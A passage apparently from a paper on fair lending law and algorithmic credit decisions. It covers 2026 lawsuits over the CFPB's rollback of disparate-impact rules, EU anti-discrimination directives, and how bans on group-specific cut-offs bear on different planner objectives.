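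The change could still be overturned. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to block the rule, according to their lawyers' announcement (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case. Disparate-impact liability also survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, so mortgage lenders in particular still have reason to look for alternatives. The Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact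 rule*).

European Union law also restricts group-specific cut-offs but retains a test of whether a less harmful alternative exists. Directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit direct discrimination by ethnic origin and sex, respectively, in the supply of goods and services, though member states may permit positive action. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A lender will struggle to show that its model is necessary if another model would serve the same aim with less disadvantage to that group.

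Wilms and Heitz propose their front as a benchmark for finding alternative rules that reduce inequality while keeping the decision maker equally successful. However, the front includes group-specific rules, so a lender can fall short of it and still have no lawful alternative. The relevant comparison is with the best rules that treat all groups the same. The search also doesn't choose a point on the front, because it holds the decision maker's level of success fixed.

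Bans on group-specific cut-offs matter most for the equality and maximin objectives, since a sum planner who uses one matrix for everybody wants a shared cut-off anyway. But if the panel sets the harm of refusal at 4 for group F, a loan benefits F's applicants at any score above 0.26 instead of 0.31, and the sum planner would also want a lower cut-off for them. The retreat from disparate impact mainly weakens the legal support for the equality objective, since that doctrine concerns differences between groups and never required lenders to do their best for the worst-off. A maximin planner in the United States may still be able to define the worst-off group by low income. The ECOA does not protect low income as such, although it forbids lenders to discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance.
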